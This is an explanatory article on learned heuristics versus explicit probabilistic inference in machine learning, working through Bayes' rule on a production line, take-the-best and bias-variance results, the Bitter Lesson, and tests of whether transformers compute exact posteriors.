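# Learned Heuristics and Explicit Probabilistic Inference in Machine Learning

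## What is a learned heuristic, and what is explicit probabilistic inference?

Machines often have to answer questions that the available data do not settle, such as whether a patient is ill or which word comes next in a text. They can do this in two broad ways. A *learned heuristic* is a fast rule from input to output that a machine acquires in training and that works on familiar cases without representing why it works. In *explicit probabilistic inference*, the machine starts from explicitly stated hypotheses, a degree of belief in each, and a probability of the data under each, and computes its answer from these by the rules of probability.

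People use heuristics all the time, such as judging an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it (Tversky and Kahneman, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). This works within any one scene because farther objects do look less sharp. But people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air. They can use the rule without knowing anything about air or light, so they get no warning when a change in the air makes it unreliable.

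In machine learning, the rule is usually stored in a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until its outputs are close to the right answers. This doesn't require the network to learn the cause behind the examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a test of this on networks trained on orbital mechanics. A network that had learned Newton's laws should follow them when it extrapolates from a small amount of information. Instead, the networks behaved as if they had developed separate heuristics for separate tasks, and these did not generalise.

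Those networks lacked the right *world model*, an internal representation of the states and laws that generate the data. Good answers do not prove that a system has one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game. They instead ask whether some simple function of a network's internal activity recovers the state of the world.

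### Bayes' rule on a production line

Suppose 1% of the parts from a production line are defective. A sensor flags 90% of the defective parts and 5% of the good ones. If the sensor flags a part, how probable is it that the part is defective?

In a batch of 10,000 parts, about 100 are defective, and the sensor flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are good, and it flags 495 of those. That makes 585 flags, of which 90 are correct, so the probability that a flagged part is defective is 90/585, or about 15%. This is much lower than the figure near 90% that many people expect, because good parts are so common that even a small error rate on them produces many more false alarms than true ones.

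Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

where the upright bar means "given". P(H) is the *prior*, the belief in the hypothesis before the data, here 0.01. P(D | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, here 0.90. P(D) is the overall probability of a flag from any cause, which is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585. The result, P(H | D), is the *posterior*, the belief in the hypothesis after the data: 0.009/0.0585 = 0.154. Medical tests have the same arithmetic. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, works through a virus test that is right 80% of the time, for an infection that 0.1% of people carry, and a positive result raises the chance of infection only to about 0.4%.

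A posterior also yields forecasts. Suppose an inspector runs the flagged part past the sensor again, and the sensor's errors on the two passes are independent. The chance of a second flag is 0.90 if the part is defective and 0.05 if it is good. Weighting each chance by the posterior probability of its hypothesis gives 0.154 × 0.90 + 0.846 × 0.05, or about 0.18. This weighted average over all the hypotheses is the *posterior predictive*.

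A network could instead be trained on the line's past records, each of which gives the sensor's reading and what an inspector later found. About 15% of flagged parts turned out to be defective, and training for accurate prediction pushes the network's output for a flag towards that frequency, so it learns to output about 0.15. This is correct, but nothing inside the network needs to correspond to the 1%, the 90% or the 5%. As long as the line runs as before, nobody could tell the network and the explicit calculation apart from their answers.

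### Two changes to the line

Suppose a bad batch of metal arrives and 20% of parts are now defective, while the sensor works as before. The probability that a flagged part is defective rises to 0.18/0.22 = 0.818, but the network still outputs 0.15. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it was trained on. The explicit model is easier to correct because its prior is a single number that represents the defect rate. The model outputs 0.154 until someone changes that number from 0.01 to 0.20, and 0.818 afterwards.

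A trained network's output has the frequencies of its training data built in as a prior, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) shows by writing that output in the form of Bayes' rule. If the prior changes but the likelihood doesn't, which is called label shift, an engineer can also correct the network by reweighting its output, without retraining it. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) takes this approach. On the production line, the network's output of 0.154 is equivalent to odds of 2:11. The odds of a defect before any flag have risen from 1:99 to 1:4, a factor of 24.75. Multiplying the network's odds by this factor gives 4.5:1, or a probability of 0.818 again. But the engineer has to know both the old and new defect rates, and that nothing else has changed.

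People make a similar-looking mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave subjects short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some subjects were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of 5.44. The subjects gave essentially the same probabilities in both, which means they ignored the prior, while the network uses an outdated one.

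Suppose instead that the defect rate is back at 1%, but the sensor has drifted and now flags 20% of good parts. The right answer is 0.009/0.207 = 0.043. The network outputs 0.15, and this time the explicit model is no better. It calculates correctly but gives 0.154, because its stated likelihood is now false. Statisticians call this *misspecification*, meaning that none of the hypotheses under consideration describes the process that produced the data. The model allows for good parts and defective parts, but in both cases it assumes that the sensor behaves as it did before the drift.

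The explicit model can do even worse if it estimates the defect rate from the share of parts flagged. This refinement is sensible, and it would have handled the bad batch without help, because the share flagged rises to 22%, which fits only a defect rate of 20%. With the drifting sensor, the share flagged rises to 20.7%. Because the model's false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%, it attributes the whole increase to defects and raises its estimated defect rate to about 18%. It then gives a flagged part a 0.80 probability of being defective, when the true probability is 0.043. The network's estimate, which has not changed, is much closer.

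### Kinds of uncertainty, and two tests for probabilities

An engineer who sees only the flags cannot tell bad metal from a bad sensor. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about whether a working sensor will misfire on the next good part is *aleatoric*, because it comes from chance in the process itself. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain if we knew the exact probabilities of the outcomes for a given input.

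*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty can be removed only with data from a different source, contrary to the common definition of it as the part that more data would remove. On the production line, for example, the share of parts flagged depends on both the defect rate and the false-alarm rate. If both are unknown, no number of flags will separate them, but opening a few flagged parts would. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself contradictory. The rough division is good enough for most purposes, provided nobody assumes that more data of the same kind will remove all epistemic uncertainty.

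Any source of probabilities can be tested for calibration and coherence, however it works internally. Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match actual frequencies, so that claims given a 70% probability come true 70% of the time. They are *coherent* if they are consistent with one another under the axioms of probability, whether or not they match the world. On the original line, the network's 0.15 is well calibrated. If the network also gave 0.95 for the part being good, its outputs would be incoherent, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. After the sensor drifts, the explicit model is still coherent but badly calibrated. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that probabilities are useful, since a machine that ignored the sensor and gave every part on the original line a 1% chance of being defective would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which parts to inspect.

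### Three distinctions

Arguments about the two approaches often treat "explicit", "hand-written" and "Bayesian" as if they meant the same thing. They come apart along three lines.

A model can be explicit whether people wrote it or a machine learned it. A *Bayesian network*, for example, is a diagram in which arrows join variables and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In a standard example, the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. In *Bayesian Networks* (1997), Pearl calls such a network a model of the environment rather than of the reasoning process. If the sprinkler breaks, an engineer can delete its arrows and keep the rest of the diagram, with no retraining. Many such networks are written by hand, but Pearl notes that algorithms can also learn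 both the tables and the arrows from data. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) combines a learned model with explicit inference. A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, writes many candidate probabilistic models of a user's problem. Ordinary inference software then computes the posterior under each, and the final answer weights the candidates by how well they fit the data and how likely the language model was to propose them.

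Another is when the inference happens. A Bayesian network performs inference at query time. *Amortised inference* moves this computation into training. Engineers train a network once to output approximate posteriors directly, and after that no inference runs for each query. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) describes the usual method. A simulator draws hidden values and generates data from them, and the network learns to map the data to a posterior over the hidden values, after which each new data set takes almost no computation. The formal definition in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) covers only cases drawn from the distribution for which the network is built. So a network amortised on simulations of the line at a 1% defect rate would fail on the bad batch just as the ordinary network did, even though it learned from a correct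 probabilistic model. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) addresses this limitation with a network that takes a description of the prior and the likelihood as part of its input. Such a network can take a new defect rate as input, but its output is still an approximation.

A *Bayesian neural network* keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. As Valdenegro-Toro explains, training produces a posterior over the weights, and each prediction averages the outputs of many weight settings, weighted by that posterior. With millions of weights, computing the exact average is infeasible, so practical systems average over a sample of settings.

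The remaining distinction is between probabilities that people can read directly and those that stay implicit. The network on the production line displays its 0.15 but not the defect rate behind it. A language model's developers can print the probability it assigns to every possible next word, but none of these is the probability that a bridge will hold. If a user asks for that probability, the model will produce a percentage, but the percentage is just more generated text, and it is an open question whether it matches whatever drives the model's other answers.

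| System | Where the model comes from | When inference happens | What people can read off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb ("reject every flagged part") | No stated model; the rule comes from experience | Before use, if at all | No probabilities |
| Bayesian network | Hand-written, learned, or both | At the query | Prior, likelihood and posterior |
| Bayesian neural network | Hand-chosen design and prior; learned weights | In training, with averaging at the query | Output probabilities; the weights mean little to a reader |
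| Amortised network | Usually a hand-written simulator | In training | The posterior, without the steps to it |
| Language model | Learned from text | In training; how much also happens at the query is in dispute | Next-word probabilities; beliefs about the world stay implicit |

### What a posterior can be about

The word "posterior" hides a further ambiguity, since it can refer to beliefs about quite different things.

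In a Bayesian neural network, the posterior is a distribution over weights, which are useful only for making predictions. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, illustrates this with linear regression, where the Bayesian procedure computes a posterior over weights only to average over them when predicting the output. Such a posterior can also give false confidence. After a million records from the original line, it would be very narrow. Nearly every plausible setting of the weights would output about 0.15 for a flagged part, and the outputs would still agree after the bad batch arrived.

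The production-line calculation was about the hidden variables of a task, such as the condition of this part or the defect rate of this batch. These variables have a meaning outside the machine, and an inspector can check them. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates uncertainty about inferred quantities from uncertainty about future observations. On the production line, the 0.154 probability of a defect is about an inferred quantity, and the 0.18 probability of a second flag is about a future observation.

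Beliefs about the world at large, such as "the supplier changed its alloy in March" or "closing this valve will injure someone", are the ones people would most like an advanced system to report, but they are also the hardest to compute. There is no short list of alternatives to weigh, and nobody can write down how probable a given newspaper article would be if the supplier had changed its alloy. Bengio's *AI Scientists* (2023) proposes a posterior over whole theories, each of which includes an explanation of the observations. To answer a question, the system would average the theories' answers, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Listing every theory is impossible, so the plan is to amortise the inference by training a large network to generate theories one at a time, each with a chance proportional to its posterior probability. Good results with posteriors over weights, or over the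 hidden variables of a small task, are only weak evidence that this would work.

### Where the dispute comes from

The debate over shortcuts and full calculation is older than modern machine learning. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, argued that economists credit people with computations they cannot perform, and that theories of choice should reflect people's limits. In two chess positions that Simon tried, looking only for clearly winning lines cut roughly 10^24 possible continuations to fewer than 100. Tversky and Kahneman then documented the systematic errors that such shortcuts cause. In artificial intelligence, the expert systems of the early 1980s ran on hand-written rules, which Pearl found brittle and hard to debug. Probability had fallen out of favour because the calculations grew exponentially with the number of variables, as Communications of the ACM recounts.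 Pearl (1986) set out to describe human inferential reasoning in terms of probability, and Bayesian networks made the calculations practical for many problems. Deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, later moved the field back towards rules, but these were learned rather than written by people and are hard to read. The stakes are higher for advanced AI than on a production line, because many theories can fit the same data and disagree about what a given action will do. Bengio worries that current training may leave a network relying implicitly on just one of them, so that it acts with confidence where another theory that fits the data equally well predicts major harm. An explicit posterior would in principle show that disagreement to the people responsible for *oversight*, meaning their ability to see what a system is doing, foresee what it will do, and correct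 or stop it. They would still have to notice when the stated model itself was wrong, as with the drifting sensor.

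## When do simple heuristics predict better than fuller inference?

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, and that people would sometimes gain nothing from a more complex method "even if direct costs and opportunity costs were zero". They call these cases less-is-more effects. The usual defense of heuristics is that they save effort in exchange for some accuracy, which implies that anyone with unlimited time and free information should do the full calculation. Gigerenzer and Brighton reject this trade-off as a general law.

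Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of a baseball player running to catch a high ball. Players fix their gaze on the ball, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This takes them to the landing spot, which they could in principle calculate instead from the ball's speed, angle and spin and from the wind. The rule works only once the ball is high in the air, and just after the hit a player needs a different version. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore judge heuristics by their *ecological rationality*, meaning how well a rule suits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. A rule can do well by this standard even if it breaks the norms of logic or probability.

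### Take-the-best on two cities

The best-studied rule of this kind is take-the-best. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) tested it on the populations of German cities. The rule uses yes-or-no facts, called cues, to decide which of two cities is larger. A cue's *validity* is how often it points to the larger city when it distinguishes the two. For example, in 87% of the pairs in which only one city has a major-league football team, that city is larger.

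Suppose someone has to choose between Hamburg and Cologne. If they have heard of only one, they pick it and stop. If they have heard of both, they go through the cues in order of validity.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Major-league football team | 0.87 | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
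| State capital | 0.77 | Yes | No |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| University | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | No | No |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | No | No |

The first four cues don't separate the cities. The fifth does, so the person picks Hamburg and ignores the remaining cues, including the licence plate, which points to Cologne. Hamburg is the larger city, with about 1.65 million people to Cologne's 0.95 million. Counting the yes answers would have produced a tie, because each city has five. But the rule also makes mistakes that no later cue can correct. For example, it ranks Nuremberg above Duisburg because only Nuremberg was an exposition site, although Duisburg is larger.

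Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all pairs of 83 cities, using simulated people who knew different amounts about them. Take-the-best averaged 65.8% correct while looking up less than a third of the available facts. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for this sort of problem, averaged 65.7%. It gives every cue a weight, allowing for the overlap between cues, and adds up the results. But the regression's weights came from the same cities used for the test, so the comparison did not measure how well the methods predict new cases.

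### Twenty data sets

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran that comparison in 1999 on 20 data sets, covering subjects such as house prices, school drop-out rates and how long mammals sleep. The task was always to predict which of two objects scored higher on some quantity. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Besides take-the-best and regression, they tried *tallying*, which gives every cue equal weight and counts how many favour each option, and a *minimalist* rule, which works like take-the-best but goes through the cues in random order.

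| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct when fitting | Correct when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was best at explaining data it had already seen, but it lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost four. Regression lost more because of *overfitting*, which means that some of the patterns it had picked up were accidents of the training sample. Take-the-best predicted best, although all it learned from the data was how to rank the cues by how much to trust them. This ranking is the only difference between it and the minimalist rule, which it beat by six points in prediction.

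Collins points out in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings* that the drop-out data had 18 variables but covered only 57 schools, half of which were used for training. Nobody should expect plain regression to work well on so few cases. Data sets like this do come up in practice, but a simple rule that beats regression on them might not beat a method designed for small samples.

Later studies of the city data compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a neural network and programs that learn decision trees. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that take-the-best matched or beat these methods only when the training set contained no more than about 40% of the cities. But Chater and colleagues included the training cities in their tests, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton tested only on unseen cities, take-the-best was more accurate than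 the other methods at every sample size.

A study of seven investment problems compared 14 optimising models, some of them Bayesian, with the rule of splitting money equally among the options. The models used ten years of stock data to estimate their parameters, while the equal split needed no data. The equal split ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and no model consistently earned better returns.

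### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard formula from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method is run separately on many samples from the same source, its *bias* is the gap between its average answer and the truth, and its *variance* is how much its answers change from sample to sample. *Noise* is the variation in the world that no method can predict.

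Suppose the drawing for a rod specifies a length of 10 mm, but a new machine cuts rods that average 10.4 mm, with a variance of 1. An engineer measures four rods and has to predict the length of the next. The average of the four measurements is unbiased but has a variance of 0.25, so its expected squared error is 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Always predicting 10 mm has a bias of 0.4 mm but no variance, so its expected squared error is lower, at 0.16 + 0 + 1 = 1.16, even though it ignores the measurements.

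With seven or more measurements, the average predicts better than the fixed guess. At 25, its expected error is 1.04, while the fixed guess's remains 1.16. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found the same kind of reversal in the house-price data from the 1999 contest. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but worse after 100.

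Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how the cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that re-estimates each cue's validity after accounting for the cues ranked above it. On the city data, this version was less accurate than take-the-best and about as accurate as the more complex methods, because the noise in the extra estimates outweighed the information they added.

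The benefit depends on the environment. In an artificial environment with highly redundant cues, take-the-best predicted better than the version that accounts for overlap. In another, with unrelated cues, it predicted worse, even though it had no bias there. The importance of the cues in that environment fell steeply, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, where the later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best gives the same answers as a linear model with the right weights. But it still had to learn the order of the cues from a sample, and it did so less reliably than the other version. Whether a heuristic predicts better therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on how well the heuristic fits the structure of the problem.

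These results support building strong assumptions into a predictor when data are scarce, but they don't support learned heuristics in general. Researchers chose the form of take-the-best, and only the order of its cues comes from data. A large neural network, by contrast, has many adjustable weights and can fit very complicated patterns, including accidental ones. A neural network was among the methods that did worse on the city data, but this provides little evidence about a network trained on an enormous data set.

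### The Bayesian reply

The engineer can also combine the measurements with the drawing. Suppose experience with similar machines suggests that their true averages typically differ from the drawing's 10 mm by about 0.4 mm. The corresponding prior is a bell curve centred on 10 mm with a variance of 0.16. Bayes' rule then gives the average of four measurements a weight of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.25) = 0.39 and the drawing a weight of 0.61. The expected error is about 0.06 + 0.04 + 1 = 1.10, which is lower than using either the measurements or the drawing alone. With 25 measurements, the weight on the data rises to 0.8 and the expected error falls to 1.03.

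A Bayesian with an infinitely strong prior would always predict 10 mm, and one with a negligible prior would use only the measurements. Parpart and colleagues proved a similar relation for tallying and take-the-best. To get tallying, they start from a regression in which each cue's direction is known and add a prior that concentrates the weights near zero. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink, and the ratio between any two approaches 1. A choice between two options depends only on these ratios, so in the limit the model just counts the cues favoring each option.

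Take-the-best needs a different prior, which reduces the influence of the overlap between cues in the data but leaves each cue's own validity unchanged. The model is ordinary regression when this prior is very weak, and it becomes take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong and the model follows only its strongest cue.

When the strength of the priors was varied, an intermediate strength predicted best on all 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, with both models. For the model that leads to tallying, this held with 10, 20 and 115 training comparisons, wherever the data set was large enough. The paper concludes that heuristics succeed because they contain strong assumptions that roughly fit the environment, and that throwing information away is not an advantage in itself.

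Much of the case for heuristics still holds. Parpart and colleagues agree that simple rules can beat regression on small samples, and their explanation also relies on a built-in bias that suits the environment. But they reject the claim that no fuller method could do better, and on these data sets some fuller method always did.

That method is harder to find in practice. The researchers identified the best strengths by trying many and seeing which predicted the test comparisons best. Someone with only ten comparisons would have to choose a strength without seeing the test comparisons. In the tallying experiments, the cue directions also came from the full data set, which a real learner wouldn't have. A badly chosen prior can be worse than none. If the new machine were off by 2 mm rather than 0.4 mm, the engineer's blend would have an expected error of 2.53 after four measurements, compared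 with 1.25 for the plain average.

Parpart and colleagues also deliberately leave out of their proof how much computation the models need. They allow that people might use heuristics because the better intermediate models are too hard to run. The equivalence also doesn't turn a heuristic into explicit inference, because a person who follows take-the-best gives the same answers as a Bayesian with an extreme prior but has no stated prior that anyone could inspect or change.

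Heuristics can also be part of Bayesian inference. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) describes how people use the timing of activations in a system to infer which components cause others to activate. A model that reduced the timing data to simple counts before doing approximate Bayesian inference matched people's judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristic accounts. So people who use a shortcut such as counting may also be weighing hypotheses.

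### Counting the cost of thinking

If computing has a price, the most accurate method may not be the best one to use. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build this into the definition of a good heuristic. Of all the methods that a given brain can run, the resource-rational one maximises

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of computing it]

where E means the expected value, and the cost includes whatever else the brain could have done with the same time and effort.

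Suppose a quick rule is right 71% of the time and costs 10p to run, while a fuller method is right 75% of the time and costs £1. If a correct answer is worth £10, the quick rule nets £7.00 on average and the fuller method £6.50. If a correct answer is worth £100, the quick rule nets £70.90 and the fuller method £74.00. This is the trade-off between accuracy and effort that Gigerenzer and Brighton wanted to displace, but the two accounts are compatible. When there is a less-is-more effect, the choice is easy because the cheaper method is also more accurate.

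Working out which method is worth the effort also takes effort, but Lieder and Griffiths argue that people rarely have to do this, because evolution and learning have mostly done it for them. They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present their approach as a way to build models rather than as a standard for judging people. Some evidence suggests that people don't trade off accuracy against effort perfectly. When judging which way dots are moving, for example, they collect more evidence before deciding than the best policy would. Researchers also have to guess how many resources the brain's computations use, and their method is to revise these guesses when predictions fail. A good fit after several revisions is therefore weak evidence that people make the best use of their resources. This is less of a problem for computers, because engineers can measure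 the resources they use.

Learning from past inferences could also explain some human errors. People sometimes neglect the prior, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with engineers and lawyers, and sometimes give new data too little weight. *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (Dasgupta et al., 2020) proposes that both errors arise because the brain amortises inference with limited capacity, and so becomes accurate on common kinds of question at the expense of rare ones. Someone whose past problems depended mostly on the data will learn to rely on the data, and will then neglect the prior in a problem where it matters. In the paper's experiment, changing the mix of questions people met changed whether they neglected the prior or the data. If the theory is right, a bias that looks like a failure to reason probabilistically may come from having learned to do so on a different set of problems.

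### "The Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is a well-known argument against elaborate reasoning in artificial intelligence. Sutton concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Search and learning from self-play similarly succeeded in Go 20 years later. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed features such as edges. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but says progress based on it eventually levels off.

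A difference in scale largely explains why this seems to contradict the evidence from take-the-best, where strong built-in assumptions led to better predictions. The fixed guess of 10 mm predicted better with four measurements but worse with 25, and take-the-best lost its lead on house prices as the training set grew. Sutton describes what happens when computation and the amount of training it allows keep growing for decades.

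One of Sutton's own examples suggests that the lesson does not count against explicit probabilistic inference. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to systems based on *hidden Markov models*. Such a model treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, with a probability for each step from one state to the next and for the sound that each state produces. A program recognises speech by working out which states are likely to have produced the recording. This is explicit inference with a prior and a likelihood, and Sutton counts it as a success because its probabilities came from data rather than from experts.

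Deep learning later did much better still at speech recognition, with even less human knowledge built in. People had chosen the structure of the hidden Markov models, and that structure was also a limitation. Sutton's lesson is therefore a strong argument against relying on hand-written hypotheses, including hand-written Bayesian networks. But it doesn't support replacing calculation at the time of the question with a fast learned rule, because one of the two methods Sutton recommends is search, which a chess program does when it has to choose a move.

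A system that learns its hypotheses and then weighs them explicitly would be consistent with the lesson, provided that the weighing also improves with more computing power. A harder problem is that people might not be able to read the hypotheses. Sutton expects the contents of a capable mind to be "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and warns against looking for simple ways to think about them. If so, the hypotheses that predict best may be impossible for people to follow, and people would learn little about what the system believed even if it reported exact probabilities for them.

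## Does training a network to predict already make it Bayesian?

The network on the production line learned from a single line with a constant defect rate, so it could not adjust when the rate changed. Engineers can instead train a network on many varied batches and give it some results from the current batch with each question. The best possible predictor then gives the same answers as Bayes' rule, even though nobody has programmed a prior or a likelihood into it. Real networks range from very close to this ideal to far from it.

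### Why good prediction leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose 10% of batches are bad and have a defect rate of 20%, while the rest have a defect rate of 1%. Engineers train a network on inspection records from 100,000 batches. For each batch, the network receives the result for one part and predicts the result for a second.

The first part is defective in 2,000 of the 10,000 bad batches and in 900 of the 90,000 good ones. The second part is also defective in 409 of those 2,900 batches (400 bad and 9 good). A network that has learned the frequencies will therefore output 409/2,900, or 0.141, after a defective first part. Bayes' rule gives the same number. One defective part raises the probability of a bad batch from 0.10 to 2,000/2,900, or 0.69, and the posterior predictive probability is 0.69 × 0.20 + 0.31 × 0.01 = 0.141.

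Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give the general proof. Training usually minimises *cross-entropy*, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Let θ be the task (here, the type of batch), c the examples supplied so far, x the new question and y its answer. Write p(y | x, c) for how often y is the answer, across the whole mixture of training tasks, when the network receives x and c. For any fixed x and c, the expected loss is

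−Σ_y p(y | x, c) log q(y | x, c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term, H(p), is the *entropy* of the answer, which measures how uncertain it is and does not depend on the network. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals p. If the examples bear on the answer only through what they reveal about the task, the rules of probability give

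p(y | x, c) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c)

This is the posterior predictive, and its prior is the frequency of each task in training.

The proof describes the lowest point of the expected loss, which a real network may not reach. Reaching it requires enough data to represent the whole mixture, a network capable of computing the answer, and a training procedure that finds the right weights. The proof also covers only questions drawn from the training mixture. If no sensor drifted in the training data, the loss does not constrain the network's output when one does.

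Xie and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2022 to explain *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They studied text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which have unseen states. To predict such text well, a network has to infer which member of the mixture produced the prompt. Wu (2026, *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*) points out that the result depends on assumptions about how regular and distinguishable the members are, and is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

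### Choosing the prior on purpose

Since the training mixture acts as the prior, engineers can choose a prior by choosing what to train on. Müller and colleagues turned this into a method in 2022, called *prior-data fitted networks*. Researchers write a program that generates random learning problems and train a network to predict held-back answers from each one. A user can then give the trained network a real data set and get predictions in a single pass, without further training. This is amortised inference, although the network outputs predictions rather than a posterior over hidden variables.

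The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions for tables of data. *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that it was trained on millions of artificial tables generated by simple random causal models and Bayesian neural networks. Later versions compete with the best conventional methods. According to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the developers' own report, that version beat XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, on every classification data set with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and on 87% of larger ones. XGBoost ran with its default settings, but the new version also outperformed tuned tree-based programs and matched a system that spends four hours tuning and combining models.

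The size limits have also loosened. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists limits of 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the first version of TabPFN, 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns for TabPFN-2.5, and a million rows and 200 columns for *TabPFN-3* (2026), which appeared in May. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) followed in September. Large data sets are difficult because the usual design compares every row with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of rows. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a conventional model can also be faster once fitted, because TabPFN processes the data set and makes its predictions in the same step.

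These results show that the artificial prior is useful for real tables, but not that the network computes accurate posteriors, because nobody knows the exact posterior for a real table. The network's uncertainty depends on the prior its designers chose, and that uncertainty can be badly wrong for data that the prior would rarely generate. Further training on real data improved TabPFN-2.5's predictions, which suggests that the artificial tables still differ from real ones in ways that affect its predictions.

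### Checking networks against the exact posterior

Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks simple enough that they could calculate the exact posterior and compare it with the network's output at every step. In one task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols. The network receives pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to predict the output for a new input. There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10^18) possible mappings, too many for the network to memorise.

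All the mappings start out equally probable, and each pair eliminates those inconsistent with it. After five pairs, 15! mappings remain, and 14! of them send the new input to any given unused output. Each of the 15 unused outputs therefore has probability 14!/15! = 1/15, and the five used ones each have probability zero. The entropy of this forecast is log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A sixth pair reduces it to log₂ 14, or 3.81 bits.

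Agarwal and colleagues trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers use attention to look up relevant earlier items in a sequence. On inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence, the network's predictions diverged from the exact posterior by an average of 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence would be this size if the network gave about half of the 15 outputs a probability of 0.069 and the rest 0.064, when each should get 0.067.

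Another task used hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence started with the probability tables of a newly generated model, so the network only had to apply the prior and the likelihood, not learn them from examples. After each symbol, the exact method moves the current beliefs forward using the transition table, multiplies each state's probability by the chance of that state producing the symbol, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The transformer's average divergence was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats over 20-step sequences, the length used in training.

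The network did worse on sequences longer than the 20 steps it was trained on. The average error in its entropy was 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, 0.0125 at 30 and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the network had learned an updating step it could repeat, because the error grew smoothly, with no jump at step 21. This is plausible, and 0.0288 bits is still small, but nearly 400 times the error at 20 steps. They also trained a version without attention in its last two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but 1.79 bits at 50. Someone who tested only at the training length would have concluded that both versions followed Bayes' rule closely.

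The theorem applies equally to every kind of network, but some designs failed:

| Network | Mapping task: error in bits | Hidden Markov task: error in bits | Recall task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

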